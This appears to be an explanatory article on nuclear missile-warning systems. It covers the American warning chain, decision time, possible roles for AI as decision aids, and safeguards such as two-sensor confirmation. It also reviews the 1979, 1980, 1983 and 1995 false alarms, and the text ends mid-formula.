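# Nuclear warning systems that show disagreement: display design, confirmation by two kinds of sensor, and limits on automated escalation

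## How does a missile warning reach the person who can order a launch?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state's leaders learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. It includes a warning system, whose crews have minutes to decide whether a missile attack is real. They can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a missed attack). Armed forces have used computers in this work since the 1950s, and are now deciding how much of it to give to artificial intelligence and what safeguards to require.

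All nine states with nuclear weapons have some form of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but their systems differ a lot. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe the American and Russian systems as vast, dating from the Cold War and each serving a single decision-maker. They describe China's system as simpler and newer, and say that councils oversee those of India and Pakistan. According to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, the American system has more than 250 parts, including satellites, radars, fixed and flying command posts, undersea cables and plain telephone lines.

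The Pentagon gives this system five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces (including ordering them to stop), and managing their training, deployment and upkeep. The system must always deliver a president's order and never allow a weapon to go off without one, two requirements that are in tension throughout. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* justifies this effort on the grounds that a nuclear deterrent works only as well as the network that commands it.

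Outsiders can follow the American warning chain in some detail because the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted 111-page military instruction on missile warning through a freedom of information request. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, by the institute's director, Hayes (2026), goes through the document point by point. The instruction dates from 2011 and a newer one may have replaced it, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds.

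### From the plume to the order

A rocket's exhaust plume is hot enough to show up in infrared from space. The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect these plumes within minutes of liftoff, from orbits that keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado run the satellites and combine their data into reports of events. Most of the launches they see threaten nobody in the United States. Hayes notes that crews see between six and 20 missiles on an uneventful shift, but can see hundreds in a day during a war such as the one between the United States and Iran.

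U.S. Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, divides warning into three roles. Detection means distinguishing a real event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, from known satellites overhead and from noise like the aurora, solar glare or interference. Discrimination means analyzing the event's location, heading and other characteristics to decide whether it threatens American interests. Notification means passing the result to command centers, by computer or by voice, telling them who launched what, when and where.

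Some anomalous reports occur in each role. Strategic Command can adjust their rate but concedes in the instruction that it can never reduce it to zero. If the crew sets a low threshold for a plume, it will catch faint missiles but also more glare, and raising the threshold to remove the glare may cause it to miss a missile.

How certain a warning must be before it is sent depends on the harm a mistake would do. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, commanders have chosen what they call assured warning. They send reports as fast as possible and accept more false ones, since troops use the warning mainly to take cover. For an attack on North America, Strategic Command insists that the information be unambiguous. Hayes is sceptical of this requirement because information usually arrives degraded, and he thinks a system designed on the assumption that it will be clear is likely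 to mislead the people who rely on it.

The procedures also loosen as tension rises. In peacetime, an operator in the battlefield warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice, to prevent accidental reports. In a crisis or war, the site commander may drop the second action. This rule applies to battlefield warning, not strategic warning, but both use the same infrared satellites and some of the same ground stations, so a fault in this shared equipment could cause errors in both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition makes several supposedly separate channels err together. A channel here is one route that evidence of an attack takes from sensor through processing to report.

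Large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain can also detect and track the missile as it coasts through the middle of its flight. The military uses the term "dual phenomenology" for relying on two sensors that detect different physical effects, usually the infrared from the missile's exhaust and the reflection of a radar beam.

All these reports go to missile warning centers and to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters. Under a U.S. Space Force directive (2022), the warning squadrons supply sensor information, which the centers and NORAD turn into threat assessments for the president, the secretary of defense, the Canadian prime minister and other users. NORAD's commander is responsible for assessing whether North America is under attack.

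That assessment takes place in a series of conference calls. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026), a space policy scholar (not Hayes), describes the calls during an imagined Russian first strike. In the first calls, participants weigh the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, they confirm the details and coordinate a response in a missile attack conference, then oversee the sending of orders in a final conference. The calls connect the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Strategic Command and the Pentagon's command center, and each follows a script.

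Few warnings get past the early conferences. According to figures Hayes cites from Barbara Marsh's 1985 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, routine conferences more than doubled from their late-1970s level as relations with the Soviet Union worsened in the early 1980s. Conferences to evaluate a possible threat rose fourfold over the same period, but only six events led to the more serious threat assessment conference. No comparable figures are public for recent years.

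The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. A military aide stays nearby with the "football", a briefcase that holds war plans and communications equipment. The president keeps the "biscuit", a card with codes that prove the president's identity. The president can choose a prepared strike, ask planners to adapt one to the crisis, or decide not to strike. The Pentagon's command center turns any strike order into a short encrypted emergency action message. It sends the message by radio and satellite at the same time, and to submarines on very low frequencies that penetrate seawater. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act before anything launches.

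### Where the minutes go

A missile from another continent can reach the continental United States in less than 30 minutes. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack. For a missile from a submarine, which can fire from much closer, he allows only minutes. The president gets whatever the rest of the chain leaves over:

time to decide = flight time − time to detect and assess − time to send the order and launch

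Hays does not put a number on each step, so the figures in this example are invented to illustrate the subtraction. Suppose that detecting the missile, tracking it, conferring and reaching the president take ten minutes, and that sending the order, checking it and launching take five. A 30-minute flight then leaves the president 15 minutes to decide. A 12-minute flight leaves no time, because the warheads would land three minutes before the American missiles could launch, even if the president decided instantly.

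Physical limits on detection take up some of those minutes. A satellite cannot detect a missile until its engine ignites, and a radar cannot detect it until it rises above the radar's horizon. People use many of the remaining minutes to pass on and confirm the warning. In the battlefield warning system, whose voice procedures are public, the reporting crew reads a set announcement, repeats part of it, polls the participants one by one, and answers "Nothing Heard" for anyone who fails to respond. Cutting such steps would save time but make it less certain that everyone has heard the same thing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2007) required that any improvement to the system preserve timely warning, adequate conferencing and timely delivery of orders, all of which take time from the same half hour.

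The subtraction matters because of an option called launch under attack: launching missiles after warning of an attack and before the incoming warheads destroy them. Land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions an adversary knows. If the president waits for certainty, many of them may be gone. If the president launches on a false alarm, nobody can call them back. (Usage varies here. Hays calls this option launch on tactical warning, and keeps "launch under attack" for a response that follows the first detonations.)

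A president does not have to meet that deadline. Submarines at sea are the part of the force most likely to survive a first strike, so the United States could absorb the attack and retaliate later, when there would be no doubt that it was real. American plans include elements of both launching before impact and retaliating afterward, and the government is deliberately vague about which it would choose because it believes uncertainty deters attack. The deadline therefore comes as much from the wish to save the silo-based missiles as from the speed of the incoming ones. It also does not apply to every nuclear decision. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders might have days or weeks in other scenarios.

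### Where software acts and where AI might

Software has always processed sensor data before it reaches the crew. The air defense network of the 1950s used computers to process radar data, the first missile-warning radars automatically filtered their cluttered returns, and by the 1970s the warning satellites relied on automated recognition of missile exhaust plumes. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the present technology as semi-automated.

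Most current proposals concern either sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one track or assessment, or decision aids, which are programs that sort, assess or recommend but leave the decision to a person. Some proposals are more modest. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a symposium that AI should find the fastest and most secure path for an order, because no human operator could judge a hundred possible routes. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance needs. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had said earlier that he would like to give a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

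| Step | Software already at work | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a plume | Recognition of infrared signatures | Telling missiles from space debris and solar reflections (Hays) |
| Tracking by radar | Filtering of cluttered returns | Fusing several sensors and telling warheads from decoys (Saltini and colleagues) |
| Notifying command centers | Distribution of event messages and removal of duplicates (Hayes) | Detecting jamming or intrusion and rerouting traffic (Hays) |
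| Conferring and briefing | Distribution of correlated sensor data (Hayes) | Modeling an adversary's reactions (Hays); preparing options faster (TWZ) |
| Sending the order | Encryption of messages | Choosing the safest and fastest path (TWZ) |

The argument for the upper rows of this table is that clearer data would give people more time. Hays argues that if AI could determine earlier whether a plume is a threat, more officials could join the calls and talk for longer. But officials might use the extra time to act sooner instead. Hays recommends prioritizing resilience over speed, since a faster chain may skip the sensors that would have contradicted the first report.

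The question is pressing because the Space Force is replacing its few large infrared satellites and adding many smaller ones of mixed quality. The Pentagon has certified the current satellites for nuclear warning through a formal process meant to exclude ambiguity and error. A signal from them alone might be enough to wake the president. Nobody has publicly settled how much weight to give the newer, uncertified sensors, or how to certify a program that combines them all.

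Very little from the right-hand column of the table is publicly known to have reached the warning chain. Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that Strategic Command would use AI to speed up human decisions, with a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Congress had already put a similar principle into its defense law for 2025. But as of January 2026, Hays found no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said work on it continued, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

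Saltini and colleagues, however, thought it highly likely in 2025 that AI integration had begun, citing agreements between AI companies and the government's nuclear weapons laboratories. Those agreements cover research and the evaluation of models, so they are weak evidence about the warning chain. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* uses contracts and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering through "left of launch" work, which aims to predict an enemy launch or disable the weapons before it happens.

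Much of this disagreement is about where NC3 ends. In 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly in its NC3, but he thought that using AI in neighboring intelligence and conventional systems was almost certain to affect nuclear decisions. A president might then hear an assessment without knowing that an AI model had shaped it. He particularly fears automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which stress and haste make worse. The Pentagon classifies its rules for certifying NC3 systems, so outsiders who have seen no AI in the chain cannot rule it out.

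### Three safeguards

A dissent-visible display is a decision-aid screen that shows the main assessment alongside who or what disagrees with it and why. Dual-channel sensing requires evidence from two separate channels before anyone treats an attack as confirmed. A ban on automated escalation would stop a machine from taking, or in practice determining, a step toward wider or nuclear conflict without a deliberate human decision.

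Governments usually describe limits on automated escalation more loosely as human control, the principle that people decide on nuclear use. The American and Chinese presidents endorsed this principle in November 2024, but governments seldom define it in such pledges. "Dissent-visible dashboard", another name for the display that shows disagreement, and "dual-channel sensing" are descriptive labels, not official terms. The established military term for confirmation by two kinds of sensor is dual phenomenology.

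## What went wrong, and what went right, in past false alarms?

Cold War warning crews already had early versions of two of these safeguards: a second channel and some way to see that reports conflicted. Four false alarms tested them. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are better documented than the other two, because officials described them almost minute by minute and the government has since declassified much of what they wrote. What we know about the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995 comes mostly from interviews, memoirs and later analysis.

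### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On November 9, 1979, the warning display at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a simulated Soviet missile attack as if it were real. It showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400. According to the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, NORAD had been testing software on its 427M computers, and the test scenario somehow crossed into the live display. The system then automatically sent the warning to other command centers, as its designers intended.

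The NORAD crew could not tell at once that the attack was false. Sensor data exposed the error, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Some sensors reported directly to the Pentagon's command center and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Within 60 seconds, officers at both places noticed that the direct reports did not match NORAD's display. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine missiles.

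Senior officers had meanwhile joined a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. According to Brown, they judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment, so the two figures may measure different intervals.

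Before that, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president. Some retellings go much further. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article for a military website, adds that commanders notified the president and that the Soviet Union raised its own readiness in response. Both accounts conflict with Brown's memo, which says that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went to a higher alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but he wrote within two weeks of the event. A note to Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* records that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, also complained to Carter about reports that nobody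 had told the president or the defense secretary. Those reports are hard to reconcile with Smith's claim that commanders notified the president.

The cause is less certain than people commonly believe. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this. But after four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

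Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated any chance of a repeat, but it happened again four months later, on March 5 and 6. The Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980) describes how, on the first day, a radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and passed the result to NORAD, whose crew spotted the error immediately. On the second day, test data again entered the system as real data. The more durable remedy was to move testing out of the mountain. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm but had not received the money. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, reports that the government spent $16 million on an off-site test facility after the alarm.

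### June 1980: screens that contradicted one another

The next failure began with a test message that NORAD constantly sent to three other command centers (SAC in Nebraska, the Pentagon's center, and an alternate center in Maryland) so that each could check that its line was working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty circuit in the device that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so a count of 000 could become 002 or 200.

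NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it never showed a false missile. The other centers' screens did, and they rarely agreed. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, pieced the sequence together from several official accounts that conflict in places. The main readings, with June 3 times in Washington time, were these:

| When | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate center | NORAD |
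|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 2,020 missiles for six seconds | None | 9,000, briefly | None |
| June 3, 2:25 a.m. | 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | None | None | None |
| June 3, 2:31 a.m. | 2,020 land-based missiles | None | None | None |
| June 3, from 2:37 a.m. | Unclear | 200 submarine missiles, then 220 land-based ones | None | None |
| June 6 | 2,000 land-based missiles | 6 | 2,020 | None |

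When the system is working, all four centers have the same data, so a real attack should have produced much the same picture at each. The different totals pointed to a fault in how the data reached the screens. The timing also made no sense. Two missiles became 200 in 18 seconds, and the Pentagon's screen showed the 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the alarms for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Air Force personnel told the senators' staff that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the sequence did not resemble an attack, and the centers were receiving different indications.

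It is hard to say how much the disagreement between centers contributed on its own, because each center's own displays also showed contradictory data. The satellites and coastal radars sent data on submarine missiles directly to all four centers, so officers could compare it with NORAD's processed version. They had a weaker check for land-based missiles, since the large northern radars reported only to NORAD. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false because there was no indication of an attack from any sensor.

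The alert escalated even after NORAD had judged the warning false. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller had sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD declared all clear at 2:28, and SAC soon told the crews to shut the engines down but stay aboard. At the Pentagon, the duty officer convened a routine conference at 2:39, and NORAD assessed the information as false a minute later. Even so, at 2:49 the officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, which set off further precautions, including the takeoff of the Pacific Command's airborne command post. NORAD issued its formal "no" at 2:54. SAC ended its alert at 2:58, 33 minutes after the first false missiles appeared.

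Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the duty officer had escalated the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous. If everyone already believed the data were wrong, they could have stopped much earlier, and NORAD had reported several times before its formal answer that there was no attack. Podvig suspects that the operators kept following the checklists because the checklists had no entry for a system that they did not trust and could not explain.

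Another reason for the delay was that NORAD's crew, who were best placed to explain the numbers, had no way before June 6 to inspect what their computers were sending out. They had to assume that the other centers saw the same data as they did. The centers' data conflicted from the first minute, but officers had to discover this by telephone. In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Brown listed the crew's inability to check outgoing data as one of three causes, along with the failed circuit and software that was poor at detecting errors. He thought that fixing any one of them beforehand would have prevented the false alerts or shortened them.

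To find the fault, NORAD returned its computers to their June 3 configuration and tried to reproduce the error, which recurred on June 6. A software change meant to catch a repeat did not work in time, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. NORAD issued its formal "no" in three and a half minutes, compared with 29 minutes on June 3, and SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. GAO lists this event as a second threat assessment conference, apparently by mistake, since a White House memo from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places it below that level.

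The repairs made contradictions easier to see and harder to ignore:

- NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning with zeros in it.
- Any real warning leaving NORAD now triggered an alarm there, and the crew could examine what had gone out.
- Engineers added a stronger error check, a cyclic redundancy code. It attaches to each message a value calculated from the message's contents, so that the receiving computer can detect a burst of corrupted digits. The older, simpler checks had been stripped off and restored as messages passed through the system, which left gaps in which an error could go unnoticed.
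- SAC's duty officer, who had been told to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, now had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's data first, under most conditions.
- The centers kept a secure telephone line open among themselves. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, circulated after the first alarm explains that people could use this line to override false computer displays.

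NORAD also switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which was the surest protection against the same fault striking twice.

The 46-cent chip that newspapers made famous does not explain everything. Podvig points out that random twos cannot produce the reports of six missiles or 9,000. Brown told Carter in July that the suspect circuit could not be made to fail again in tests, and in August that the physical cause was still unknown. Another 552 circuit boards of generally similar design remained in the system.

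Official assessments of the danger differed too. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and several more decisions stood between starting engines and attacking. GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Both can be true, because a false alarm can be far from causing a launch and still alarm the other side when it sees bombers being readied. The senators worried instead about whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray or erroneous data had come first. Officers who learn that contradictory screens mean a computer fault might dismiss a real attack if an enemy deliberately caused the screens to contradict each other.

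The best-known anecdote from these years may belong to this alarm rather than the 1979 one. In a memoir, Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted how an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call informed him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979. Podvig connects it with June 3, 1980, which fits the hour and perhaps also the figure of 2,200, since it consists of twos and zeros. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the exact numbers and the one-minute margin are somewhat uncertain whichever date is right.

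### September 1983: a satellite system that was not ready

In the American false alarms, the sensors gave correct readings, and the errors came from computers further along in the warning system. The Soviet alarm of 1983 was harder to judge because the error came from the satellites themselves.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Tension was high, with new American missiles about to arrive in Europe and a NATO nuclear exercise planned for that autumn (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. A siren sounded, and Petrov looked up at a large red screen that read "LAUNCH", according to an interview quoted in Intel Today's *On This Day* (2025). The satellites first signaled one American missile, then others,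 five in total (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*).

Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense. He also knew the software unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as an engineer who spent most of his time refining the warning system's algorithms, and says the system went into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm.

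Many accounts add that ground radar supported Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, the radars showed nothing unusual, but they would have picked up incoming missiles only minutes later. The lack of a radar detection was therefore weak evidence when Petrov had to decide, and became strong evidence only after enough time had passed. Radar did more to confirm his judgment afterward than to guide it. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that sunlight reflected off high clouds and reached the satellites at an angle that made it look like rocket exhaust.

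NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* tells the popular version, in which Petrov had a gut feeling, paused despite protocol, and may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. There is little reason to doubt his account of what he did, but it is less clear what would have happened otherwise. Petrov could not launch anything. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, and at least three more levels stood between his post and a decision. Soviet forces were also organized mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterward. On a warning alone, the leadership might have issued a preliminary command that readied the forces, but the missiles were not supposed to launch until there were nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

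That is a strong argument against the claim that Petrov averted a war single-handedly, but it assumes that leaders would follow doctrine, and in a crisis they may not. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide. Nobody can test either view. Petrov could not know how his superiors would react, and he told them the alarm was false while the computer was reporting an attack.

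The Soviet government published no inquiry like Hart and Goldwater's. One semi-official Russian history places the episode in July 1983, perhaps by mistake. The defense minister spoke sternly to the system's chief designer. In 1984 the Soviet Union put a warning satellite into an orbit that gave it a different angle on the American missile fields, but it is unclear how far the alarm prompted this.

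### January 1995: a research rocket

Petrov's reasoning depended on the assumption that nobody would start a nuclear war with only a few missiles, but Russian officers in 1995 had to consider an attack that might begin with just one.

On January 25, scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Its signal on a Russian early-warning radar looked like it might be from a missile launched by an American submarine. Russian planners had long feared that a first strike could open with a single warhead exploding high above the country to blind its radars and disrupt communications. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

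The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Meanwhile the radar crew kept tracking the rocket, and within minutes they could tell that it was not heading for Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, as planned, about 24 minutes after launch.

There is little evidence for the common claim that Yeltsin was minutes away from ordering a nuclear strike. The briefcase connects the president with the defense minister and the general staff, so its activation shows that the warning had reached the top, not that anyone was choosing targets. Yeltsin was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reasons to appear in command. Russia has released nothing comparable to Brown's memos against which to check the story. Its satellites could watch the American missile fields at the time, and the lack of any launch report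 from them should have counted against a general attack, but it is not publicly known whether anyone consulted the satellite data or how much it influenced the assessment.

The remedy in this case had little to do with sensors, because the problem was a letter that had gone astray inside the Russian government. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint center in Moscow to share data on missile launches, but they never opened it.

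### Which safeguard caught each error

| Alarm | Second channel | Visible contradiction | A person's doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Decisive: satellites and radars showed no attack | Direct sensor data did not match NORAD's display | Arose within a minute, from the sensor data |
| June 1980 | Decisive: sensors showed no attack | Screens also differed from center to center | Quick, but did not prevent the alerts |
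| September 1983 | Too late to guide the first judgment | Five missiles did not fit the expected attack | Decisive at Petrov's post |
| January 1995 | Role unknown | None known | Role unknown; further tracking by the same radar settled it |

Four successes in four alarms don't show that the system is reliable. A system with a 50 percent chance of failing at each alarm would still get through four of them about once in 16 tries. The cases available for study were also always likely to be ones that ended well, because if one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be no declassified memos and few historians to study them.

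A rate also needs a count of the occasions on which the system could have failed, and that count depends on how those occasions are defined. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), Brzezinski told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, only a few of which went on to a threat assessment. NORAD estimated that computer or communications faults produced false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of them before that June. With zero launches, the rate is zero whether the count is four, seven or 147, but how much confidence that rate deserves depends heavily on which count is used.

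Some less famous false alarms are more awkward. In October 1979, according to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a West Coast radar indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Comparing computer screens would not have revealed a faulty chip, because the sensor was working and the object was real.

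Conditions also changed between alarms. Engineers replaced equipment and commanders rewrote procedures, so the system that failed in June 1980 differed slightly from the one that had failed in November 1979. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same false warnings could have had more dangerous results during a serious crisis, or if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests. None of the four alarms tested his argument. They also provide no evidence about missed attacks, because no attack took place.

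## How does confirmation by two kinds of sensor work?

In 1979 and 1980, American officers dismissed false warnings of attack because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. This check worked because satellites detect the heat of a burning engine, radars detect the echo from a solid object, and few things other than a missile produce both. However, the two signals arrive at different times, so a warning crew may have only one of them for several minutes.

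### First heat, then an echo

An infrared satellite detects a missile while its engines burn, roughly the first three to five minutes of an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight. The satellite sends an alert within seconds of detecting the heat, as Deccan Herald's *A web of sensors* explains. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile about 90 seconds after launch, and an alert can reach a command center within three or four minutes. Once the engines shut down, the plume disappears, and the warhead coasting through space is too cool for most warning satellites to follow.

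A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up whatever bounces back. The pulses travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile until it has climbed high enough. A ground radar can detect an object at height h from a distance of roughly

d ≈ √(2Rh)

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers. An object 200 kilometers up comes into view about 1,600 kilometers away. At 1,200 kilometers, close to the top of an intercontinental missile's path, it comes into view about 3,900 kilometers away.

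A radar's location therefore matters as much as its power. Suppose a missile covers 10,000 kilometers in 30 minutes at a steady speed, and a radar can detect it from 3,500 kilometers away. (These numbers are invented, and a real missile's speed varies.) A radar next to the target would detect the missile ten and a half minutes before impact. A radar 3,000 kilometers closer to the launch site would detect it nine minutes earlier. The United States gets this kind of advantage from its radars in Greenland and Britain. But even the forward radar would not detect the missile until ten and a half minutes after launch, well after the satellites' first alert. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast can come into radar view much sooner after launch, but its flight is also shorter.

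Whatever causes a false signal in one kind of sensor seldom affects the other. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can look like a missile's plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar no fast-moving object to track. In October 1979, a West Coast radar detected a falling rocket stage and misidentified it as a submarine-launched missile. The stage had no burning engine for a satellite to detect.

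When a satellite and a radar agree, a missile is almost certainly in flight, but they can't establish what it carries or why somebody launched it. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 had a real plume and returned a real echo, so a second sensor would have confirmed the launch without showing that it was harmless. What settled the matter was the rocket's path. (Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, doubts that Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase that day at all. Some evidence suggests that somebody demonstrated it to him the day after.)

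Disagreement is harder to interpret. If a satellite reports a launch and the radars report nothing, the satellite may be wrong, the missile may still be below the radars' horizon, a radar may be out of order, or an attacker may have blinded it. Slides by the physicist Postol (2022) show how a nuclear explosion high above a radar could blind it. The explosion's X-rays would ionize the air 60 to 80 kilometers up, and the ionized air would absorb the radar's signal.

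### What Strategic Command's instruction requires

The most detailed public evidence of how a military applies this idea is SI 534-16, the redacted and possibly outdated instruction that Hayes analyzed. A 2022 U.S. Space Force directive gives warning units the same two tasks, detecting missiles and detecting nuclear explosions, within the same warning system, so the basic arrangement was still in place that year.

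Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. The passages that Hayes quotes are less strict: they require the system to be capable of dual phenomenology, but they allow a single sensor or its operator to notify command centers. The two accounts are compatible if "alert" means the later judgment that North America is under attack. In that case, one sensor can start the conference calls, and the second matters most when NORAD's commander has to decide what the first report means. A stricter rule may also exist in a redacted passage or another document.

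Strategic Command rates infrared and radar coverage separately. A system is green if it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat could come, yellow if it covers from 25 percent up to that level, and red below 25 percent. Two green ratings do not guarantee that both kinds of sensor cover the whole area. If each system covers 75 percent of the same area, the overlap could be as small as 75 + 75 − 100 = 50 percent. If each covers half the area, both are yellow and they might not overlap at all. A commander who relies on confirmation by both kinds of sensor (dual phenomenology) needs to know the overlap as well as the two ratings.

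Some other checks in the instruction look like a second channel but provide less independent evidence. For battlefield warning, Strategic Command rates satellite coverage of an area as green only if two infrared sensors can observe all of it from different angles. One satellite can place a missile only somewhere along a line, but a second gives another line, and the missile is where they cross. This "stereo" coverage locates the missile more accurately and can expose a glint of sunlight that is visible from only one angle. But both satellites measure heat, so an aircraft's afterburner could show up on both.

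Releasing a battlefield report takes two actions, but one operator performs both while looking at the same data, so the procedure provides no new evidence about the missile. Hayes warns readers not to confuse this procedure with the two-person rule, which requires a second person.

The network can also make one piece of evidence look like two. It sends each satellite or radar report over several routes, including a fast route for peacetime and a slower one meant to survive an attack. Software must delete the duplicates so that the computers do not process one detection twice. Operators can cause similar confusion by reporting one missile under two track numbers. When this happens in the battlefield system, they must cancel one report immediately and correct the record in a voice conference. If a fault keeps generating false reports, they may have to shut down the equipment that sends them.

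Outages matter because an empty radar screen is evidence against a satellite's report only if the radar is working and covers the right area. In the battlefield system, each unit rates itself by the worst of its sensors, processors and communications, so a unit with perfect sensors but a dead communications line can't rate itself fully capable. If a unit's status changes for more than two minutes, or the crew expects it to, the crew must immediately report the outage, its cause and the likely time of repair.

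For strategic warning, two ground sites can process the satellite data in parallel, though only one is in charge at a time. If both fail completely, crews switch to a contingency mission with its own rules for releasing reports and deadlines for voice reports. The details are redacted. If the data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain fail, sensor crews read their data aloud to the warning center in a set format. The instruction also mentions "walkers". Hayes thinks they are probably officers who move between consoles to gather information and sort out discrepancies.

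These precautions also matter in peacetime. Hayes cites testimony that burst water pipes in December 2010 and January 2011 disrupted systems at Strategic Command's headquarters and displaced staff for several days. Aging fans there also caught fire about once a month until 2010.

### Two standards, one set of satellites

Hayes sums up the standard for strategic warning as "nearly error-free", while Strategic Command's own phrase is the softer "little room for error". Either standard is far stricter than the assured warning that battlefield commanders use.

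A simple formula shows how far apart the two standards can reasonably be. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, a commander should send a warning when the probability of a real attack is higher than

p = F / (F + M)

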